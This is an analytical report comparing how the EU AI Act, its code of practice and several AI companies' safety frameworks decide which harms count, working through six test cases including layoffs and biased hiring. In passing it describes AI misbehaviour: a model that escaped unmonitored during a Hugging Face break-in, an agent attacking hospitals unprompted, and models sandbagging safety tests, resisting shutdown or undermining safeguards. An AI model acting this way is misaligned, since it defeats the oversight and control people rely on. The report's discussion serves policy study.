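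The duty to assess and reduce these risks applies to developers of models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a smaller model, for example because it has very many users. The experts who led the drafting of the code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have this duty. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years.

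### Four risks that developers must always assess

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out a procedure for applying the definition. Independent experts wrote the code, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Following it helps a developer show that it complies with the Act but isn't conclusive evidence. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

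Signatories must always assess four risks:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** a model enables an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to build.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

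For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the probability and severity of the harm. It also sets its own measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and must justify its choices. It may release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable after allowing a safety margin.

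The EU's list is wider than California's because it includes manipulation and help for human hackers. Google DeepMind's framework also covers manipulation, but OpenAI's leaves it out.

### How developers look for a fifth risk

Signatories must also search for other systemic risks before they release a model. The first appendix to the chapter guides the search, which works as follows:

1. The developer lists risks that the model could pose, using the Act's five types of effect: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It takes into account past incidents, near misses, evidence from similar models and information from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
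2. It analyses the nature of each risk. Three characteristics are essential: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Six others contribute, including speed, irreversibility and the potential for chain reactions.
3. It analyses possible sources of the risk, such as the model's abilities, its tendencies and the number of businesses that use it.
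4. It decides which risks on its list are systemic and adds them to the compulsory four.

In the first step, the developer must draw on a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, public mental health, democratic processes and "economic security". "Discriminatory bias" also appears among the possible sources of risk. The appendix does not mention employment, though a developer could treat mass unemployment as a risk to economic security or to society as a whole.

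The second step could exclude many risks. Suppose a developer finds that its new model ranks older job applicants too low, and that a much weaker model from three years ago did the same. The developer could conclude that the bias isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and stop assessing it, even if employers now use the new model to screen millions of people. That would be harder to justify if the bias had grown as the models became more capable.

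The developer must describe its search for risks in a report to the AI Office, so an official can ask why the developer left one out. This is an advantage over California's law, which requires no such search. But the code doesn't expressly require the developer to give a reason for each risk it rejects.

If a developer finds a fifth risk, it must analyse that risk and decide whether it is acceptable, as with the other four. It doesn't have to define capability tiers if they are unsuitable for that risk. This flexibility could help with economic or social harms, which may depend more on how many organisations use a model than on its test scores.

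### How discrimination came off the compulsory list

Large-scale discrimination was on the compulsory list in the first two drafts. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six risks, according to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins: cyber offences, weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. A Commission explainer from the same month, reposted by IEU Monitoring (2024), also gave "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk.

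CDT (2024), a digital rights group, wanted the discrimination entry widened. It argued that the term "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect discrimination against small minorities, and that the word "illegal" was too narrow because it is unclear how the law applies to these models.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept both qualifiers. It listed five risks because the drafters had moved automated AI research into the entry on human oversight. The discrimination entry excluded intentional misuse but covered a model that passes illegal discriminatory patterns on to many products. This closely resembles the hiring case, in which many employers' screening tools may run on one model.

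In March 2025, the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the list of systemic risks to four. It moved discrimination to an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration", along with privacy and child sexual abuse material. The drafters said they had focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They thought some of the removed risks were serious but better handled by other laws.

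| Version | Discrimination | The economy |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | One of six compulsory risks | Not one of the six |
| Second draft | One of five compulsory risks | "Economic stability" is an additional risk to consider |
| Third draft | Optional | "Financial system stability" is optional |
| Final code | An example to use in the search | "Economic security" is an example to use in the search |

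The final version was a partial concession to the critics. Developers must now start with a broad list of possible risks and can't treat the whole subject of fundamental rights as optional. But the code still includes the requirement critics objected to most, that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities.

### The argument over the short list

In their published statement, the drafting chairs called this requirement the core of the Act's definition. They asked the Commission to confirm that developers' duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. On this reading, even a common harm isn't systemic if much weaker models can cause it just as well.

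CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) argues that this makes the Act apply the same test twice. The rules cover a model only if it is unusually capable or influential, so CDT thinks its developer should then assess all the large-scale harms it could cause. A familiar bias becomes much more dangerous when thousands of products share it. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) reports that the politicians who negotiated the Act took a similar view in a public letter. Caroli had worked on the Act in the European Parliament.

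The chairs have the stronger argument from the definition, because "specific to" would mean little if any widespread harm could qualify. But the recital mentions bias and discrimination, so it would be hard to argue that the legislators meant to exclude them entirely. CDT cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better but showed more prejudice against its speakers. A bias that grows with capability could count as a systemic risk even under the chairs' reading.

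The other dispute is whether existing laws fill the gap. CDT points out that fundamental rights impact assessments cover only some deployers. A company that builds a hiring tool must manage the risks it can reduce through its own design, but it often can't retrain the underlying model. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights only if they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and many developers don't run a platform that large.

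In a letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of organisations including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19 objected that under the third draft, independent assessors would examine only the risks the developer had already identified. A risk the developer left out could therefore go unnoticed. The organisations also rejected the argument that the EU should copy companies' existing safety frameworks to make compliance easy, because most of those frameworks did little about human rights.

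The model-hosting company Hugging Face criticised the list for different reasons in *EU AI Act* (2024), written about the first draft. The company argued that the drafters had followed the largest developers in emphasising remote dangers such as loss of control. It thought harm was more likely to come from careless commercial use on a huge scale, such as faulty AI-written code that causes widespread outages. It also worried that small companies would struggle to test for risks that scientists hadn't clearly defined.

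Hugging Face's argument only partly supports putting discrimination back on the list. The company considered discrimination better grounded than several other entries but doubted that a developer could measure it without knowing how people would use the model. It wanted developers to share more information so that independent researchers could study risks in context. Some of its confidence that other dangers were remote looks dated after two years of rapid progress, particularly in cyberattacks, but its point about widespread use still applies.

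### What developers must report after an incident

The Act's definition of a serious incident is much easier to meet than its definition of systemic risk. Under Article 3(49), an incident is serious if an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to any of these outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
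- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to require a report under the code, and the harm needn't be specific to advanced capabilities. The deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. It is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health (including mental health), property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights law.

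A developer may therefore have to report a harm that it didn't have to assess in advance. The report can affect later assessments, because developers must consider serious incidents and near misses when they next search for systemic risks. A series of reports about biased hiring would make it harder for a developer to leave discrimination off its initial list, although it could still decide that the risk wasn't systemic.

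This only works if the developer learns about the harm. The code requires signatories to check sources such as police reports, news coverage and social media, and to tell users and other companies how to report incidents. A death after a long chatbot conversation may well reach the news, but someone rejected by a screening tool may never know that a model was involved.

### Who signed, and when enforcement began

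The European Commission (2025) publishes a list of the code's signatories. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first to sign, in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it was still subject to the Act and its wider definition of systemic risk.

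The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the Act, the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has identified a fifth systemic risk. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and have to publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The code doesn't create a public register of the risks that developers have identified or rejected.

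### The six cases under the Act and the code

In the table, the harms happen in the EU and the developer has signed the code. The fourth column gives the most relevant of the examples that the developer must use in its search.

| Case | Act's definition | One of the four risks? | Example for the search | Serious incident? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Counts | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
| Intrusion | Counts | Yes | Not needed | Yes |
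| Suicides | Possibly | Probably not | Public mental health | Yes |
| Hiring | Depends on the reading of "specific" | No | Non-discrimination | Yes |
| Layoffs | Uncertain | No | Economic security | Probably not |
| Opinion | Probably | Probably not | Democratic processes | Probably not |

The weapon and the intrusions count under both the Act and the code, but only the weapon counts under California's law. The intrusions fit the entry on cyber offence, and also the entry on loss of control if the developer couldn't reliably direct its agent.

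The 60 suicides affect public health, but a developer could argue that less capable chatbots pose the same danger. The deaths also don't fit the entry on manipulation well, because the chatbot doesn't strategically target a large population. The developer must still consider public mental health when it looks for risks. It must also report each death within ten days of learning that its model was involved, though it can combine reports of similar incidents that happen close together.

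The gap between the Act and the compulsory list is largest in the hiring case. Rejecting 40,000 people because of their age affects fundamental rights, and a bias that passes from one model to many employers is clearly a risk that spreads across the value chain. The risk counts under CDT's reading, but under the chairs' reading it counts only if the bias is specific to advanced capabilities. Either way, unlawful age discrimination breaches EU equality law, so the developer should report it once it knows its model was involved.

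The layoffs may satisfy the condition that is hard to meet in the hiring case. If the 200 employers replace support workers because a new model can finally do the work, the harm comes directly from the model's advanced capabilities. It is less clear that losing 30,000 jobs has a significant impact on the EU market, where about 200 million people work. Lawful layoffs aren't a serious incident, so they wouldn't automatically produce a report that the developer must consider in its next search.

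The opinion case falls under the recital's reference to democratic processes, and a more capable model may well be more persuasive. But nobody in the case uses the model to target voters, so the shift in votes probably isn't "strategic distortion". The developer still has to test the model's ability to manipulate people, which could show how persuasive the model is. The developer might not learn how the model's ordinary answers affect voters unless it also studies conversations in which nobody is trying to persuade anyone.

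## Company frameworks count by capability, novelty and measurability

The four risks in the EU's code resemble the lists that AI companies had already written in their own frameworks. Companies usually count a harm only if they can trace it to a dangerous ability that a model might have, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a well-defended network. Some also ask whether the danger is new and whether anyone can test for it. Most frameworks leave out discrimination and the psychological harm that chatbots may cause.

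### From a harm to a capability threshold

A company can't test for a future terrorist attack, but it can test what a model is able to do. Frameworks therefore use capabilities to stand in for harms. OpenAI does this for biological weapons as follows:

1. It starts with the harm, an attack by terrorists using a known pathogen.
2. It describes how the attack could happen. The attacker is a novice with basic technical training, who must think of a plan, get the materials, grow the pathogen, prepare it for use and release it.
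3. It sets the High threshold at the point where a model gives this novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021.
4. It runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that the model has reached the threshold. If the results are unclear, it can bring in outside experts or commission laboratory studies.
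5. Its Safety Advisory Group looks at all the evidence and judges whether the model has reached the threshold.

A model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it could help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous agent, or if it could design and make a biological threat without human involvement. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google similarly traces the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each threshold as the minimal set of capabilities that a model would need.

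This method suits weapons risks, because a model that can't explain how to grow a pathogen can't contribute much to an attack. It suits other harms less well. Ranking older applicants too low is a fault rather than a dangerous ability, and a more capable model might do it less. The tests also estimate the most that a determined attacker could get out of a model, which reveals little about how a chatbot treats a lonely user in everyday conversation.

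Frameworks could cover tendencies as well as abilities. OpenAI already studies whether models tend to underperform deliberately in safety tests or undermine safeguards. It could also study whether they tend to encourage self-harm, but its severity threshold would probably still exclude that harm.

### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI applies its five criteria to an area of capability, such as cybersecurity, before it tests any particular model. An area that meets all five becomes a Tracked Category with its own thresholds. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

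The first criterion, that a harm be plausible, is easy to meet, because the causal pathway doesn't have to be likely.

OpenAI's second requirement is that the harm be measurable, so it can leave out a serious danger because nobody has a good test for it yet. Such a danger may become a Research Category, for which OpenAI works on threat models and tests but sets no thresholds. The Research Categories include nuclear and radiological threats, a model's ability to copy itself and resist being shut down, and its ability to carry out a long attack without human direction. The blogger thezvi objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the framework covers only specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. OpenAI could reply that a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. That is a good reason not to set a threshold, though the danger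 may still be serious.

The third criterion is severity, which OpenAI sets at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it set the bar this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. Its definition is wider than California's because it has no single-incident rule and doesn't limit "economic damage" to property. The bar also applies to the worst plausible outcome in an area of capability, so a model that could help a novice make a pathogen will reach the High threshold even if the eventual attack kills only ten people.

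The fourth criterion, that a harm be net new, does not require a new type of harm. An outcome can be new because of its scale, the cost of causing it or who could cause it. Governments could already shut down a power grid with a cyberattack before 2021, but if a model lets a teenager do it, OpenAI can treat the outcome as new. An old harm that a model leaves about as common and as expensive to cause as before would not meet the criterion.

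The fifth criterion is that people feel the harm immediately or cannot feasibly remedy it. The wording doesn't specify whether this applies to a single injury or a pattern of injuries. Nobody can reverse a death, but a company can retrain a chatbot that has contributed to several deaths and so prevent many later ones. An assessor would therefore find the harm irremediable when judging each death, but might not when judging the pattern.

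### Persuasion leaves the framework

Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in the first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023. OpenAI removed it in April 2025, saying that persuasion risks did not fit the new criteria. It did not say which criterion they failed.

It is unclear which criterion OpenAI had in mind. A causal pathway is easy to describe, for example from a foreign government's propaganda to a changed election result. OpenAI may have meant measurability, although it had already been measuring persuasion. In 2024 it rated its o1 model as a medium risk for persuasion, after comparing the model's arguments with those people had posted on a Reddit debating forum. Such a test measures how convincing a model is to one reader, but not how many voters will read the argument or what they will do next, so OpenAI may have thought that its tests didn't track the harm closely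 enough.

Severity is probably the main obstacle to including persuasion. A manipulated election could do great damage without killing thousands of people or costing hundreds of billions of dollars. But propaganda that started a war, or persuaded people to refuse a vaccine during an epidemic, could pass that threshold. Propaganda is much older than AI, though a model could make it cheaper and tailor it to each reader. Opinions usually change slowly enough for opponents to respond, but elections can rarely be rerun. Persuasion arguably meets all five criteria in its worst forms but fails at least one in its everyday forms.

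Another reason OpenAI gave was that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions at the level of society. It mentioned its support for technical standards and state laws that help people check where online content comes from. This argument is about who is best placed to reduce the harm and has little bearing on how large the harm is. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly when it let the truck safety agency ignore exhaust fumes from Mexican trucks that the agency couldn't prevent. But OpenAI has far more control over how its models persuade people than the agency had over those trucks.

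When OpenAI announced the change, it mentioned restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying among the usage rules that now cover persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that safety experts were divided over the new version of the framework as a whole. Some praised its clearer categories and its attention to newer dangers, such as models that replicate themselves, while others worried about the changes.

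### Persuasion returns as harmful manipulation

OpenAI returned to the subject a year later, in May 2026, when it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its obligations under California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. The framework names the same four risks as the code, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI says covers influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns.

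OpenAI has two definitions of a severe risk, and the newer one follows California's much lower thresholds. OpenAI (2026) described the older definition as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, and said the newer one applies relevant parts of that approach for legal purposes.

OpenAI assesses manipulation less thoroughly than the other three risks. For weapons, cyber offence and loss of control, it estimates the likelihood and severity of harm and describes three tiers of model capability. It does neither for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess the risk. It also argues that monitoring after release may work better against influence operations than tests before release.

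This reasoning has some merit, because an influence operation depends on accounts, audiences and repetition, which a company can see only once people are using the model. But monitoring after release can't inform the decision to release. Under the EU's code, developers are supposed to define tiers for all four risks, and a single exploratory paragraph seems too little. However, the published document is a summary, and the full version that OpenAI gives the EU's AI Office may contain more.

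### The rewrite announced in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as background the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that most of the framework dates from 2023, when the Critical thresholds were still hypothetical.

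In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. But it was still using the existing framework when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and it doesn't appear to have published the updated version by early December.

Nothing OpenAI has announced so far suggests that the rewrite will change which harms count. In August it mainly changed its safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the changes include monitoring every token, or fragment of text, that a model produces, which adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, likewise covers containment, monitoring and protection against misuse.

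The Hugging Face incident exposes a weakness in counting by capability. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Constantin reports that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated the model's capabilities. If a company decides how closely to monitor a model by estimating its capabilities, and the estimate is too low, the company will also lack the monitoring that might have corrected it.

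### Google's two levels of harm

Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, applies to Google DeepMind's models and covers four areas of risk: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). Google says it considers a wide range of other risks and will add areas if it finds severe ones.

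The framework has two kinds of threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of "severe" harm. A Tracked Capability Level, which is new in this version, marks a risk of "significant" harm that falls short of severe. So far Google has set tracked levels only for weapons and for models that might be able to evade human control. Google also has to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, for models that reach a critical level but not for those that reach only a tracked level.

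Google doesn't define "severe" or "significant" harm by a number of deaths or dollars. This avoids absurd results, such as counting an attack that kills 51 people but not one that kills 50. But without a number, outsiders can't check whether Google has put a harm in the right category, and even two careful assessors at Google might disagree about whether 200 deaths are severe or only significant.

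Unlike OpenAI, Google has set a threshold for manipulation, although it also calls its work exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this is expected to cause severe additional harm. Google notes that this kind of harm develops relatively slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI's fifth criterion treats similar considerations as grounds for exclusion, but Google keeps manipulation on its list and uses these considerations only to decide how much to spend on preventing theft of the model.

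### Anthropic's plain meaning

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) covers "catastrophic risk", which the company says it uses in the plain meaning of the words. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic explicitly declines to use a statutory definition and addresses California's numerical thresholds in a separate compliance document.

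The policy has four capability thresholds:

- A model can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.
- A model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.
- People rely so heavily on AI systems, and give them so much access, that the systems could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
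- A model can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself.

Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, although OpenAI and Google do. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and must explain there how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. This requirement is useful because it covers the choice of risks as well as the results. It doesn't cover non-catastrophic harms, which Anthropic leaves to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

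Anthropic published a much broader account of harm in April 2025. It sorts a model's possible effects into five types: physical, psychological, economic, societal, and effects on people's autonomy. The company uses it to think through questions such as what its usage policy should forbid. The account would cover both biased hiring and lost income, but it sets no thresholds at which Anthropic must add safeguards or hold back a model, so a harm can appear in it without affecting a release.

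| Framework | How large the harm must be | Risks with thresholds or tiers | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons, cyber, AI self-improvement | Left out |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Includes over 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | Weapons, cyber, loss of control | Listed without tiers |
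| Google, version 3.1 | "Severe" or "significant", without numbers | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research and misalignment | One exploratory threshold |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | The most severe harms, without numbers | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | No threshold |

### A few frameworks with different lists

A minority of companies count more familiar harms. NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also trains models, lists large-scale unlawful discrimination alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Cohere, which sells models mainly to businesses, includes child sexual exploitation among its examples of misuse. It also covers harm from ordinary use, such as model outputs that lead to illegal discrimination.

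Cohere is also unusual in arguing against counting some of the risks that other companies put first. It excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating models because it considers studies of them "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency", as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI's novelty criterion excludes harms that are much the same as they were before AI, whereas Cohere's demand for evidence favours those harms because researchers have had longer to study them. Cohere's approach includes discrimination but could miss a danger that develops faster than the research.

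### How a rival's weak safeguards can shrink a company's risk

A company that considers only marginal risk, the risk its model adds, can count a harm in full and still attribute very little of it to that model.

Suppose five companies each offer a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and together the models create a 1% chance of a deadly attack each year. If any one company withdrew its model, attackers would use another, and the chance would stay at about 1%. Each company can therefore correctly say that its marginal risk is close to zero, and none of the five counts the 1% risk they create together.

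Companies compare their models with other tools at two stages. To decide whether a capability is dangerous, they tend to use a fixed baseline that rivals' later releases don't affect. OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021, Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses the best models of 2023. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, companies may also look at what their competitors are doing now, which changes over time.

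Google is the most open to such comparisons. When it judges whether the risk from misuse is acceptable, it can consider whether other public models are equally capable and less well protected. Google reasons that if they are, releasing its own model probably adds little risk. It can also accept weaker security for a model if competitors protect similar models no better. Google doesn't promise to announce when it relies on these comparisons.

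If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements on three conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, OpenAI must disclose it publicly, and OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the worst in the industry, but the least careful developer could still set the standard for everyone else, since each of the others could relax its safeguards until they were only slightly better.

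Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It argues that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of development, and the world may end up less safe. It now reports the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, even when it thinks its marginal contribution is small. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, must both approve the report.

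Marginal risk is a sensible way to decide whether one company's withdrawal would help, but a poor way to decide whether the industry as a whole is safe, because each company's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk to the public is large. Anthropic's rules handle this best, since readers of its reports should at least learn how large the absolute risk is, although the rules still let the company go ahead.

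### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

The study that rated Cohere is the most detailed comparison of these documents. Researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, released it in December 2025 and later revised it. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

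Scores were low, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. OpenAI was second with 33%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting practices that others already use.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, scored above 10% for explaining what they leave out. No company scored above 10% for having a way to find kinds of risk that it hadn't already thought of. This last result matters most for which harms get counted, because a company that never looks for risks beyond its list has no occasion to explain why it left any out.

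The study has several limits. The researchers judged what companies had written, and a company may do better or worse in practice. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without publishing the test results it had promised. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. The researchers scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, so the top score describes a document no longer in force.

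When scoring the frameworks, the researchers looked for coverage of four areas: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover them all. Cohere's inclusion of discrimination did little for its score because discrimination isn't one of the four areas. A low score in this study is evidence of weak planning for catastrophes, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of harm a company considers.

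### The six cases under company frameworks

The table assumes the company named in each column trained the model. "Through the capability" means that the harm itself may be too small to count, but a model able to cause it would probably reach a threshold.

| Case | OpenAI, Preparedness | OpenAI, Governance | Google 3.1 | Anthropic 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Through the capability | Counts | Counts | Through the capability |
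| Intrusion | Through the capability | Probably counts | Probably counts | Only as a sign of misalignment |
| Suicides | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Hiring | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Layoffs | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Opinion | Doesn't count | Probably doesn't count | Probably doesn't count | Doesn't count |

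The 200 deaths in the weapon case are far below OpenAI's threshold of thousands and are not an existential threat. Both companies would still have tested for the danger, because a model that can help one user kill 200 people might help another kill many more.

The intrusions wouldn't meet California's single-incident rule, but that matters less under the company frameworks. An agent that can break into three hospital groups by itself has probably reached OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity, whatever the damage. Google's cyber threshold covers people misusing a model, and nobody directs this agent, so the attacks fit better under misalignment. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe. Hospital attacks costing $1.2 billion fall short of that, but they would be strong evidence about how the model behaves, and Anthropic would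 have to consider that evidence in its next risk report.

The 60 suicides fall below OpenAI's severity threshold and don't result from a capability on any of the lists. OpenAI studies its models' effects on emotional well-being as part of the persuasion work it keeps outside the Preparedness Framework, so a worrying result wouldn't trigger the framework's safeguards.

None of the four documents covers the 40,000 rejected applicants. NVIDIA's or Cohere's framework probably would, so the larger developers chose to exclude them, and having a framework didn't require it.

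The capability in the layoffs case is close to one that the companies track. A model that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost would meet the company's threshold for automated research, and Google has a similar threshold for its own AI research teams. Both companies track this capability because it could make AI progress dangerously fast, but neither counts the loss of the researchers' jobs as a harm.

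The opinion case falls outside OpenAI's newer framework because nobody is running a campaign, and outside Google's because nobody is misusing the model. Google might still discover the problem by accident. If its tests showed that a model could change beliefs on a large scale, the company would have reason to ask how the model affects people who only wanted a question answered.

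## Labour displacement under each test

Labour displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or hiring because a machine does the work. Almost every regime leaves out the layoffs case, in which 30,000 support workers lose $1.89 billion in earnings. The reasons differ, and only some would weaken if many more people lost their jobs.

### Where the $1.89 billion comes from

The total is a multiplication: 30,000 workers × $45,000 a year × 1.4 years' pay = $1.89 billion.

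The 1.4 comes from *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011), which uses US Social Security records from 1974 to 2008. It covers men aged 50 or younger who had worked at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees and lost their jobs when the firm shrank by 30% or more. It compares their earnings with those of similar men who kept their jobs. When the economy was growing, the gap was 25% of previous pay in the first year and still about 10% between 10 and 20 years later.

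Davis and von Wachter added up 20 years of these losses and discounted them by 5% a year, so $4,500 lost in the tenth year counts as about $2,900. The total came to 1.4 years' pay for men who lost their jobs when national unemployment was below 6%. The result depends heavily on the state of the economy:

| Unemployment when the job ends | Years of pay lost | Loss for 30,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
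| Below 5% | 1.06 | $1.43 billion |
| Below 6% | 1.4 | $1.89 billion |
| Average of all years, 1980–2005 | 1.71 | $2.31 billion |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $3.81 billion |

Support teams probably include more women and more recent hires than this sample. Women lost slightly less than men, 1.5 years' pay on average. People with shorter tenure also lost earnings, though probably less. Workers who quickly found a stable job in the same industry did better, but that would be difficult if 200 employers had just adopted the same model. Including people who left their firms for other reasons in the comparison group cuts the estimated losses by about a quarter, although Davis and von Wachter think the higher estimates are closer to the truth. Even after that cut, the layoffs case would cost about $1.4 billion.

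### The test that excludes the layoffs

The table gives the main obstacle in each regime. The last column shows whether the result would change if the same thing happened to millions of workers.

| Regime | Main obstacle | Would a larger number help? |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer safety statutes | Kind of harm: no risk to health | No |
| EU and US product liability | Kind of harm: pure economic loss | No |
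| US environmental review, by analogy | Closeness of cause: 200 employers decide separately | No |
| Data protection assessment | Closeness of cause: the loss doesn't come from using personal data | No |
| EU fundamental rights assessment | The duty doesn't cover ordinary support tools | No |
| UN Guiding Principles | Kind of harm: lawful redundancy may not breach a right | Uncertain |
| California's SB 53 | Kind of harm and the single-incident rule | No |
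| EU AI Act and code | Size: the impact on the EU market may not be significant | Yes |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Size: far below hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, for that criterion |
| Google's and Anthropic's frameworks | Kind of harm: no threshold concerns job loss itself | No |

*ASTRA*, an Indian framework for assessing AI risks (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), instead treats something as an AI safety risk if a new version of the AI could conceivably reduce it. Biased lending passes this test because a developer can retrain the model. *ASTRA* puts labour market disruption in a separate category of systemic risks that technical changes alone can't solve. It leaves that category out, although it says the category includes "some of the most existential threats posed by AI".

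This test doesn't fit the layoffs well. A developer could reduce the harm by releasing a version that refuses to do support work, but that would remove what the customers were paying for. The model causes the layoffs because it works well, so the developer has no defect to fix.

The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) classes labour market impacts as a systemic risk. It kept a section on them even though it is narrower than the first report and no longer covers bias, privacy, copyright or environmental effects. However, the report informs governments and doesn't require developers to assess anything.

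### Could displacement on a national scale meet OpenAI's criteria?

OpenAI's severity threshold includes "economic damage" of hundreds of billions of dollars. If each lost job counts as $63,000 of damage, about 3.2 million workers would have to lose their jobs to reach $200 billion. That number is plausible, since Davis and von Wachter cite official figures showing that 6.9 million Americans were laid off between 2007 and 2009 from jobs they had held for at least three years.

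OpenAI doesn't say whether its figure for economic damage is gross or net, so an assessor could count workers' losses alone or subtract employers' savings from them. If employers save more than workers lose, an assessor who uses the net figure would find no economic damage from labour displacement.

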